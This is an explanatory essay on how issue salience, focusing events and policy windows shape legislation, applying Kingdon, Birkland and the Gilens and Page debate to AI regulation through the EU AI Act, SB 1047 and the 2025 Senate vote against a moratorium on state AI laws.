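# Issue salience, focusing events and AI regulation: what political science says

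## How issues and disasters reach the political agenda: Kingdon and Birkland

Agenda setting is the process by which a few public problems get a government's attention while most get little. Political scientists study it partly to explain why large majorities can favour a law for years without getting it. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on private gun sales. An amendment to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. US public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) now shows a similar pattern. Most people tell pollsters that they want the technology regulated, but few rank it among the issues that decide their vote.

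Besides studying statistically how often policy follows opinion, political scientists have traced problems through government to see what has to happen before officials act on them. John Kingdon did this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of policymaking in Washington, and Thomas Birkland later did it for disasters. Kingdon started from officials' limited attention. They have time for only a fraction of the problems they could address, so what a majority wants has to compete with all the others.

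### Issue salience and how to measure it

Issue salience is how much attention and weight the public gives an issue relative to others. It is separate from opinion, which is the side people take. Someone can favour strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate because of the economy. A policy has a low-salience majority behind it when most people favour it but do not rank the issue among their priorities.

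The usual measure is a survey question that asks respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this question mixes up two things. The argument begins from a standard model of voting, in which a person's liking for a politician falls as the politician's positions get further from the person's own:

$$U_i = a_0 + B\sum_{j} b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^{x} + u_i$$

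Here $U_i$ is how highly voter $i$ rates the politician, $S_{ij}$ is the voter's position on issue $j$, and $Q_j$ is the politician's position. $B$ is negative, the exponent $x$ lets large gaps between the two positions count more than proportionally, and $a_0$ and $u_i$ cover everything else. The weights $b_{ij}$ measure how important each issue is to the voter, and they sum to 1 for each voter.

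In Wlezien's sense, an issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want, which is separate from how important the issue is to them. If $Q$ stands for actual policy or conditions, the gap $|S - Q|$ measures the size of the problem. An issue's score as an "important problem" is its importance weight multiplied by this gap. An issue with a weight of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1 scores 0.09, the same as an issue with a weight of 0.1 and a gap of 0.9. When answering the survey question, each respondent names only the issue that scores highest for them.

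The answers can therefore change even when people's priorities don't. To measure this effect, Wlezien took Gallup answers from 1945 to 2000 and, for the years from 1973, compared them with an index of leading economic indicators and with the margin by which Americans disliked Russia, a proxy for foreign threats. When the economy weakened, more people named economic problems and fewer named foreign ones, even at the same level of threat. Together, the two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers, a little under 60 percent in foreign answers and about 68 percent in all other answers. Changes in importance can explain at most the remaining variation. The estimate rests on 28 annual observations and rough proxies (the Russia question stopped in 1994, and Wlezien carried the last value forward), but better measures of economic conditions and foreign threats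 would only leave less variation to explain.

A small share of people naming AI as the country's top problem is therefore weak evidence that the public does not care about it. High prices or a war can lower the share by giving people something else to name. Even people who care a great deal about safety may not name AI until it causes harm. Asking people to rate the issue's importance is not much better, since Wlezien reports that ratings from "very important" to "not important at all" barely differ between issues. Behaviour is a better guide, especially whether a candidate's position on the issue changes how people vote.

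### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon argued that major policy change becomes possible when the separate "streams" of problems, policies and politics meet, an account now known as the multiple streams framework. He rejected the idea that officials identify a problem, experts draw up the options and officials then choose the best one. He drew instead on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), which described organisations where people carry ready-made solutions and look for problems to attach them to. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes each stream in turn.

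In the problem stream, officials learn about problems from indicators such as unemployment or accident rates, from feedback on existing programmes, and from crises. A bad number rarely gets attention unless it has changed. A jump in unemployment from 6 to 10 percent is news in a way that a constant 10 percent is not. Even a disaster may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry that people already had.

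The policy stream consists of proposals. Congressional staff, civil servants, academics and interest groups circulate, criticise and rework ideas, often for years, in a process Kingdon called softening up. A proposal tends to survive if specialists think it would work and that it fits their values, if the cost is tolerable, and if the public and elected officials seem likely to accept it. Because this process is slow and public attention is brief, a proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep attending to a problem only when they know a solution is available.

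The politics stream covers elections and changes of personnel, the balance among interest groups, and the "national mood". Kingdon used this last term to mean the climate of opinion as people in politics perceive it, which can differ a good deal from poll results. This partly explains why a majority can support a policy without getting it. If its members never write to their representatives, give money or change their vote over the issue, politicians may not perceive a mood at all.

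A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics can be joined. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Joining the three takes a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for a person or group that invests time and resources in attaching a preferred solution to a problem when a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis expect entrepreneurs to do better when they are persistent, have access to the people in power and can hold a coalition together.

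An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law. Kingdon built his framework to explain why officials take a subject seriously at a given moment, and scholars extended it to the final decision only later. A president can put a subject before Congress and still lack the votes to pass anything. The background-check amendment reached the Senate floor, which most proposals never do, but failed there.

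Policy windows can open without a disaster. Annual budgets and elections open them on known dates. Privatisation reached the agenda in Britain when a new government was unwilling to invest in nationalised industries, and in Germany when reunification provided an opening. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, is a closer parallel to AI regulation. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) cites research by Goyal and colleagues, who traced the law's place on the agenda to worries that member states' rules did not match. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance drew public attention and helped the law along, but they did not start it.

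Indicators can also put an issue on the agenda. The H5N1 strain of bird flu never became a human pandemic, but the slow build-up of cases gave US policymakers time to rethink how they would manage a public health emergency and who would be liable for vaccines. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a case of policymaking ahead of the event. The changes helped prepare for an outbreak but did not address the sources of the risk.

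### Birkland's definition of a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a politician's own brush with a problem. Birkland wanted something that a researcher could measure, and in 1997 set five conditions:

- The event is sudden. An earthquake comes with no warning and a hurricane with a few days' notice.
- It is relatively rare, so officials and reporters have not learned to treat it as routine.
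- People can reasonably call it harmful, or it reveals the possibility of future harm. A near miss can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or a "community of interest", meaning a group of people with a shared stake.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which gives officials little chance to settle on an account of it first.

Birkland called events that meet these conditions *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The third condition allows for what people in AI debates call a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that makes larger future risks believable. Possible AI cases include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

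Birkland (1997) developed the definition in *After Disaster* by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings to track how each kind of event affected the agenda. The main finding was that different disasters produce different politics, and much of the difference depended on who was already organised around the subject. An established community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer building. There was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, and the hearings after them tended to focus on relief for the victims. In a 1998 article, Birkland added that events also mobilise groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it.

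In their review of later research, DeLeo and colleagues note that most disasters increase unfavourable coverage and official concern, but many have no further effect. Policy windows tend to open after an accumulation of similar events, including some in neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. A window is also more likely to open if the event is severe, or if people can be convinced that nobody could have foreseen it, since the responsible officials can then discuss solutions without first accepting blame.

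### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed oiled seabirds and sea otters for weeks. Congress had by then tried and failed for fourteen years to pass a general law on oil spills. Bills on liability and compensation had repeatedly stalled, largely over preemption, or whether a federal law should override the states' own, sometimes stricter, rules. Because of these earlier attempts, drafts already existed, congressional staff knew them well, and environmental groups knew what they wanted. After the spill the opposition gave way, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers, raised the limits on shipowners' liability and let states set stricter rules.

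Ten years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident frightened the country, and well over 100,000 people left the area. But most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, official studies found no detectable effect on health, and camera crews had only the cooling towers to film. People had also been arguing about nuclear power for years. Opponents took the accident as proof that reactors were dangerous, while supporters thought it proved that the safety systems had worked, and neither side had a bill the other would accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the utilities set up their own inspection body, but Congress passed nothing on the scale of the later oil law. Birkland attributes the weaker result to the intangible harm and an already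 highly polarised political arena.

Gun politics after school shootings has followed the same course as nuclear politics after 1979, with attention rising but the law staying the same. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when a subject is already bitterly contested, each side responds to an event by flooding the debate with its own version of the problem and the solution, partly to crowd out the other side.

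Two cases cannot settle which difference mattered most, because the oil spill had more visible damage, readier bills and less entrenched opposition than Three Mile Island. They do show that neither a ready solution nor a dramatic event was sufficient by itself. Congress had workable drafts of the oil bills for fourteen years without passing them, and Three Mile Island was about as dramatic as an accident without casualties can be. When the Alaska spill happened, organised groups already had specific demands on the subject.

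### Criticisms and replies

The most serious complaint about Kingdon's framework is that it can explain anything, since any law's passage or failure can be attributed to a window opening or closing. The policy scholar Paul Sabatier was among those who objected that windows seem to be identified only after the fact. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to Kingdon, title a section of their chapter "Clear enough to be proven wrong?" and concede that most authors who cite Kingdon borrow his vocabulary and little else. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found that of 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, only 334 applied the framework.

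Defenders of Kingdon's framework have responded to criticism by turning its metaphor into hypotheses. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five. One is that proposals do better when powerful interest groups put up only muted opposition. Another is that an issue's chances rise when policy entrepreneurs can use an open window to show officials a solution that specialists already accept. Such claims can be tested with enough cases, but they concern only better and worse odds, with no figure for how much attention or how little opposition is enough. The framework helps researchers see what a proposal lacks, but it is a poor guide to when the proposal will pass. Birkland's definition of a focusing event is easier to apply, because a researcher can check its five conditions within days of an event, though the size of the effect remains unknown until later.

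Slow crises are harder for Birkland's theory to explain. COVID-19 was rare and plainly harmful, but DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, conclude that it did not meet the other criteria for a focusing event. It took weeks to reach the United States, it struck the whole world, and health officials were working on it before most of the public had heard of it. It still dominated the agenda. Across 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, no other outbreak in their analysis had nearly as large an effect on the *New York Times* or the *Congressional Record*. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. These laws provided almost entirely relief, and none was designed to prevent the next pandemic.

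They propose sorting crises by how fast indicators of a problem accumulate and how long the crisis lasts, instead of treating indicators and events as opposites. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, much like an ordinary disaster. Bird flu was slow and long, which allowed preparation. COVID-19 was fast and long, and crises of that type can open several policy windows in succession while keeping officials too busy with relief to draw lessons. The scheme is somewhat less precise than the 1997 definition because they set no fixed line between gradual and rapid.

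Hemesath and Wenzelburger question whether a ready solution is necessary. Kingdon had in mind officials with too much information and too many options. But when something is truly new, nobody knows enough to say whether a proposal would work, and specialists have had no chance to build acceptance for it. Governments sometimes act anyway, using what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call "ad-hoc solutions". These are usually precautionary, which means restricting something until evidence shows it is safe. One of their examples is the European moratorium on genetically modified crops. Trusted experts and appeals to values have more influence at such times because there is little evidence to set against them.

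A defender of Kingdon could answer that precaution is a ready-made solution borrowed from another field. The two authors partly agree, since they describe governments copying measures that had reduced uncertainty elsewhere. On that reading, a government can act without a tailored proposal but still needs an existing measure to copy. The two authors have so far supported their argument only with illustrative examples, and they say it needs testing. They also expect that as knowledge of a new hazard improves, rival camps will form around competing interpretations of it and sweeping measures will become harder to pass. This prediction conflicts with the usual advice to wait for better evidence.

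## Does majority opinion change policy? The evidence

Kingdon and Birkland followed particular problems through government. Other researchers measure responsiveness, the degree to which policy follows public preferences, by comparing what the public wanted with what the government did on each of a large number of policies. By 2003 there were enough of these studies for the sociologist Paul Burstein to review them systematically.

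Burstein gathered 30 studies from major journals and earlier literature reviews. For each estimate of opinion's effect on policy, he recorded whether there was an effect, how much it mattered, and whether the researchers had accounted for salience and for other influences such as parties and interest groups. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the estimates, and the effect was important in at least a third. It was stronger on issues the public cared about more, and it remained strong when researchers accounted for organised groups and elites.

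A few years later Burstein argued that such estimates were too high. Researchers can test whether policy follows opinion only on issues that have been polled, and pollsters ask mostly about prominent issues, where politicians have the most to fear from ignoring the public. Pollsters don't ask about a bill on an obscure point of pension accounting, so the studies leave it out.

In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein studied a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990. He concluded that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues it notices. On most proposals, hardly anyone was pressing Congress in either direction, so public inattention did not mean that interest groups were getting their way. Unlike those neglected proposals, AI regulation is a frequent subject of polls, but frequent polling does not show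 that voters will notice what Congress does about it.

### Gilens and Page

Earlier research had found that US federal policy matched majority opinion roughly two-thirds of the time. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page suspected that much of this agreement was a coincidence. If rich people and organised groups often want what the majority wants, policy can match majority opinion even when officials listen only to the rich and the organised.

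In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured or opposed a specific policy change. Gilens and his assistants then searched news reports, government data and other records to see whether the government made the change within four years.

Gilens used each survey's income breakdown to estimate support among people at the 50th income percentile, who represent average citizens, and at the 90th, who represent economic elites. The 90th percentile is only a rough proxy for elites, because a household there had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is comfortable but not rich.

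For interest groups, he took the organisations on *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of influential lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. He recorded whether each one favoured or opposed a change strongly or only somewhat, and combined the positions into a single score:

$$A = \ln(F_s + 0.5F_w + 1) - \ln(O_s + 0.5O_w + 1)$$

$F_s$ and $F_w$ are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and $O_s$ and $O_w$ are the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. The logarithms give the first few groups the most weight. Going from one strong supporter to two adds about 0.41 to the score, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.09.

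Gilens and Page scaled all three measures to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how each was related to policy change, first separately and then in a joint model:

| Whose preferences | Coefficient estimated separately | Coefficient estimated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predict policy when taken separately. The joint model in effect compares proposals that had equal support from affluent citizens and interest groups but different levels of support from average citizens. In that model, the coefficient for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the other two measures at neutral, a proposed change had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. For affluent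 citizens, the chance rose from 18 percent when one in five were in favour to 45 percent when four in five were.

When Gilens and Page split the interest groups into two kinds, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. The difference arose mostly because about twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue. An individual business group seemed to have no more influence than an individual membership group. Business groups' positions were also slightly negatively correlated with those of average citizens (−0.10).

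The joint model accounts for only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggest that imperfect measures may be part of the reason, but they acknowledge that the model may omit important influences.

### Status quo bias

The paper's most useful figure for a low-salience majority is an adoption rate that doesn't depend on a statistical model. When about 80 percent of the public favoured a proposed change, the government adopted it within four years about 43 percent of the time. When only a narrow majority was in favour, the rate was about 30 percent.

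This is status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to block change even when a majority wants it. In the United States, a bill has to pass two chambers and avoid a veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. Organised groups add to the bias because they oppose change more often than they support it. At least one group took a position on 1,357 of the proposals. Most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55 percent of those cases and supported it in 36 percent.

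Affluent Americans also got their way less often when they wanted a policy change than when they opposed one. By the model's estimates, a change failed 82 percent of the time when four in five of them opposed it, but passed only 45 percent of the time when four in five supported it. Even changes with strong support from both affluent citizens and interest groups passed only about 56 percent of the time.

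The 43 percent figure is a poor forecast for any particular bill. Some of the survey questions described ideas that Congress never seriously considered, and the four-year limit means that slow successes count as failures. A poll about oil-spill liability in the late 1970s would count as a failure, for example, although Congress passed the law in 1990. The figure also doesn't measure the public's influence, since some of the changes it counts presumably passed because other people wanted them.

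### The replies to Gilens and Page

The critics focused on the claim that average citizens have almost no influence. Omar Bashir (2015) ran the statistical test on simulated data and found that it tends to greatly underestimate the influence of people at the middle of the income scale. This is partly because average and affluent citizens mostly agree. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.78 across the 1,779 questions, so there is relatively little disagreement to show whose views counted.

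In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the affluent and the middle took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90 percent. On the remaining 185, the gap between the two groups averaged only about 11 percentage points. The affluent got the outcome they wanted on about 98 of these (53 percent) and the middle on about 87 (47 percent), close to an even split.

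Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. They accepted that ordinary citizens often get their way, but called it "democracy by coincidence" if it happens only when the affluent agree. They also pointed out that the two groups disagree on important subjects such as taxes, trade and corporate regulation. The win counts don't refute this argument, because a group can often get the policies it wants without having influenced them. But they make it hard to argue that middle-income people generally lose when they disagree with the affluent.

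The newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at questions where income groups differed in their support. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Each row stands for the same number of proposals:

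| Type of proposal | Middle-income support | Affluent support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent more favourable | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Affluent more favourable | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Affluent less favourable | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Affluent less favourable | 70% | 60% | 30% |

Within each type, adoption is 20 points higher when either group's support is 20 points higher. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is flat for middle-income support and steep for affluent support. An analyst who saw only the combined data would conclude that the government ignored middle-income people.

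How much this helps the middle depends on why the second type of proposal does so much worse. If it does worse because affluent people dislike those proposals, then the affluent do have extra influence, although the middle's support still has some effect. If those proposals are harder to pass for other reasons, perhaps because they cost more, the method overstates the influence of the affluent by attributing that difficulty to them.

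Enns believes the finding overturns both Gilens's original conclusion and his 2014 conclusion with Page, according to the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026). The case against the 2014 paper is less direct, because its joint model kept all 1,779 questions, including those on which the income groups agreed. Enns also estimated that Congress responds to the opinion of the public as a whole at least as strongly as to organised groups.

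Researchers also dispute whether the 90th percentile can stand in for the rich. Gilens and Page cite a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Enns used a survey of wealthy people and found that the views of the top 10 percent were much closer to those of the middle class than to those of the very rich. If Enns is right, the data are weak evidence about the very rich, who could have more or less influence than Gilens and Page thought.

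Some later work supports the original paper. Shawn McGuire and Charles Delahunt applied a machine-learning method to the same cases, in a reanalysis described in INET's *Affluent Authoritarianism*. Using only the policy area, the views of the affluent and the positions of a few powerful interest groups, they predicted outcomes with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this result cannot separate the influence of the affluent from that of the middle, because the two groups agree so often that their views would give similar predictions.

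The "little or no influence" claim therefore looks too strong, while the evidence that interest groups matter has held up better. The critics disputed whose influence produced the policy changes that passed, so their objections don't affect the finding of status quo bias. If middle-income and affluent Americans both want AI regulated, most of the dispute about income has little bearing on whether they will get it.

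### What happens when few people are paying attention

The Gilens and Page data cover relatively prominent issues, because pollsters had thought all 1,779 proposals worth a question. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, instead started with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looked for survey questions about them. Opinion was mostly unrelated to policy. On the highly salient issues that drew media attention, the relationship was negative, meaning that more popular proposals were less likely to become policy.

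In a second analysis, Barabas went back to published work and found that studies that start with polls and look for policies reach different results from studies that start with legislation and look for polls. Polls often contain no question about the options policymakers are considering. For example, a survey can show that most people want AI "regulated" without measuring support for the licensing or liability rule in a particular bill.

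The finding about salient issues contradicts Burstein's review and would seriously undercut the view that more attention helps a majority. One possible explanation is that media coverage partly measures conflict. A popular bill that passes quickly soon leaves the news, while one that opponents block, such as background checks on gun buyers, can stay there for decades. Heavy coverage would then be partly a result of the deadlock. Media coverage also differs from the weight voters give an issue when they choose a candidate.

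The states allow a better comparison, because fifty governments decide on the same policies for electorates with different views. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) covers 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National surveys include too few people from most states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips modelled how support varied with people's characteristics and their state. They then used census figures to weight the predictions by each state's demographic makeup.

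In "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), Lax and Phillips found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only about half the time. The two results are compatible. Suppose a measure has 60 percent support in one state and 80 percent in another, and only the second adopts it. Policy has followed the difference in opinion, but the first state's majority has lost. In practice, a majority often has to be much larger than 50 percent before the law changes.

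Salience was among the factors that mattered most in the states, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. On more prominent issues, policy responded more closely to opinion and matched the majority more often. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, found that the gap between policy and majority opinion persisted but had narrowed somewhat. After accounting for past policy, it also found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. This is better evidence that opinion moves policy than a comparison at a single date, though it covers only issues that were already prominent.

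Matsusaka (2025) cites several other studies that compared specific policies with majority opinion and, like Lax and Phillips, found that they matched about half the time. The state evidence is moderately discouraging for a majority on a low-salience issue. The majority's size makes it more likely to get the policy it wants, but the lack of attention to the issue makes that less likely.

### Culpepper and Arnold on inattentive voters

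In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains why public attention should matter. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several rich democracies. Takeover rules are technical, and most voters never think about them. Politicians therefore gain little by mastering the subject and rely on company managers, who know it well and can lobby full-time. On such questions, organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. Executive pay angered the public, which gave politicians a reason to take on business and made the managers' expertise less valuable.

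Gilens and Page note that E. E. Schattschneider made a similar argument decades earlier, suggesting that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it. Their results on business groups fit this argument but do not test it well, because the proposals were relatively visible. Burstein's random sample gives some reason to doubt it. If nobody lobbies on most obscure proposals, low salience alone does not mean that business wins. Culpepper's argument applies best where an industry has a lot at stake and is well organised.

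In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), Douglas Arnold started from legislators' fear of losing the next election. Most voters ignore most votes in Congress, but a challenger, journalist or interest group can bring one to their attention later. Legislators therefore consider how many inattentive voters would object if they found out, and how likely someone is to tell them. The danger is greatest under what Arnold called traceability, when voters can feel a harmful effect, connect it to a government action, and connect that action to their own representative's vote.

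On this account, opinion can influence Congress without anyone writing a letter or changing a vote, because legislators act before voters are roused. This is difficult to test, and Gilens and Page say they cannot measure the "latent" preferences that voters would express after the event. They did examine a related idea, that officials anticipate the reactions of groups that have not yet formed, and found no sign that this aligns policy with what citizens want.

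Culpepper's theory predicts that when a majority favours regulating an industry but the issue has low salience, the industry will get its way as long as it stays united and the subject stays out of the news. It should make little difference whether the majority is 60 percent or 80. The outcome could change if attention rises, or if a split among the companies lets politicians play one side against the other.

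Arnold's theory gives more weight to the size of the majority, because an opponent could rouse any of its members. It also predicts that such a majority will find it easier to block policies than to get new ones passed. A recorded vote to cancel existing protections, or to override state AI laws without replacing them, would be easy for a challenger to use in an advertisement. A safety bill that dies in committee leaves most legislators with no vote to defend, and voters can rarely trace a later harm to a law that was never passed. A focusing event makes that connection easier, especially if the bill already existed and people can name the legislators who held it up.

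## AI policy before any disaster, 2016 to June 2026

Between 2016 and mid-2026, governments made a good deal of AI policy without an AI disaster to prompt them. US policy began with federal research plans, ethical principles and reports. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded about 2,300 pages of these documents, 63 in all, from 2016 to 2020, partly to see which events and indicators officials cited when discussing AI.

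Few of these events and indicators concerned harm. Schiff called those about economic growth, technical progress or rivalry with other countries "traditional", and those about protests, scandals, disasters or unfairness "transformative". Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a transformative one. Traditional items made up nearly 96 percent of the events and 84 percent of the indicators. By then, newspapers had covered wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but officials hardly mentioned them.

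Schiff also counted many things as focusing events that Birkland would not, such as a program's success at a game. Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics, and advocates and specialists had put the subject there with very little help from disasters. They were less successful at turning it into specific proposals, perhaps because remedies for inequality clashed with officials' values, whereas privacy seemed to have technical fixes. Schiff coded the documents alone. They came mainly from the executive branch, so scandals may have had more effect on members of Congress.

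Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI, members later did too, but this held only for AI in general and for its economic side. Public discussion of ethics did not predict what members said, even though ethics came up in 28 percent of their messages and only 5 percent of the public's. Twitter users are a poor sample of voters, and the study measured tweets rather than legislation.

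### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union went further and wrote binding rules, again without waiting for an event. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 article in *Policy Sciences* traces the reform from 2017 onwards and attributes it to global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the preferences of actors within Europe. In this account, the EU moved in increments and tied the control of AI's risks to its older project of a single digital market, much as it had done with its privacy law. The article includes public pressure only as one possible influence on those European actors. A case study can show that this sequence makes sense but not how much each factor contributed.

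ChatGPT later affected the Act. It came out while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the final 2024 text included a chapter of rules for general-purpose models.

### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, call the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI a focusing event. That label is doubtful under Birkland's five conditions, although the launch met some of them. It happened suddenly, in November 2022, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. It was also rare, because no earlier chatbot had reached so many people so quickly.

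ChatGPT's launch is hard to classify as a focusing event because it injured nobody, and most people met ChatGPT as a free and useful product. The launch qualifies only as an event that revealed the possibility of future harm. Experts had to persuade officials that a program able to write essays pointed to something dangerous, whereas pictures of oiled seabirds needed no such explanation. The possible harm also did not fall on a definable place or group. Khanal and colleagues include the spread of generative AI in the event, but that spread took months and looks more like DeLeo's fast-starting, long-lasting crises than like a tanker accident.

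Khanal and colleagues argue that the event sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies, not that it favoured regulation. In their account, these companies are active in all three of Kingdon's streams. They hire leading researchers and fund academic work, which affects what counts as a problem. They own digital infrastructure, so their products look like the cheap and feasible solution. They also finance politicians and lobbyists. In Schiff's coding scheme, ChatGPT would count as a technical advance, the kind of event that federal officials had cited for years alongside calls for more research and investment. A launch can therefore draw attention to AI without helping the people who want to restrict it. However, Taeihagh accepts in the National University of Singapore's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* (2026) that a public backlash can still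 stop the companies.

### What the window produced

The attention gave people who wanted safety rules some of what they sought. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, after warnings in late 2022 and early 2023 that AI threatened humanity. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

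In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, judged that the policy window had been too small for what safety advocates tried to achieve. He thought the main problem was timing. The window opened before the most dangerous capabilities existed, so any rules would impose paperwork and costs immediately, while the benefits would come later. To justify such rules, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, which left some policymakers with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. Advocates then lost credibility when the evidence available at the time looked weaker. Their opponents had got to know each other during the fight over SB 1047 and would be quicker to organise next time.

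Leicht would have put more of the effort into the safety institutes, which provoked less opposition and could advise governments with some authority when another window opened. This advice depends on AI's risks growing fairly smoothly, with moderate harms that open later windows. Leicht concedes that the case is weaker if dangers arrive in sudden jumps. Anyone who expects the first serious accident to be a catastrophe has good reason to use an early window, even a small one.

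He was right to be pessimistic about the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Advocates did better in California than he expected. A year after SB 1047 was vetoed, the state senator who wrote it got a narrower bill signed, which suggests that the failed attempt had done some of what Kingdon calls softening up.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have preempted state rules without putting federal ones in their place. A later version made certain federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure conditional on states not regulating AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

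The moratorium's defeat matched the polls. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported a YouGov survey of 763 voters taken two weeks before the vote. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* put opposition at 70 percent of voters and 68 percent of Republicans, though respondents were given a statement that mentioned the loss of online protections for children. Organisations that opposed the moratorium commissioned both polls. Neither poll measured salience, so the results don't show whether the majority cared much about the issue.

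Organised opposition to the AI moratorium is easier to document. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement on behalf of the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. White House advisers and some of the country's largest companies supported the moratorium. It was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

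The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed over the preceding weekend to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on imitations of musicians' voices. Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the country music industry had won a law on such imitations. On the Monday night she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium entirely. Once its defeat was clear, even Cruz voted against it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it.

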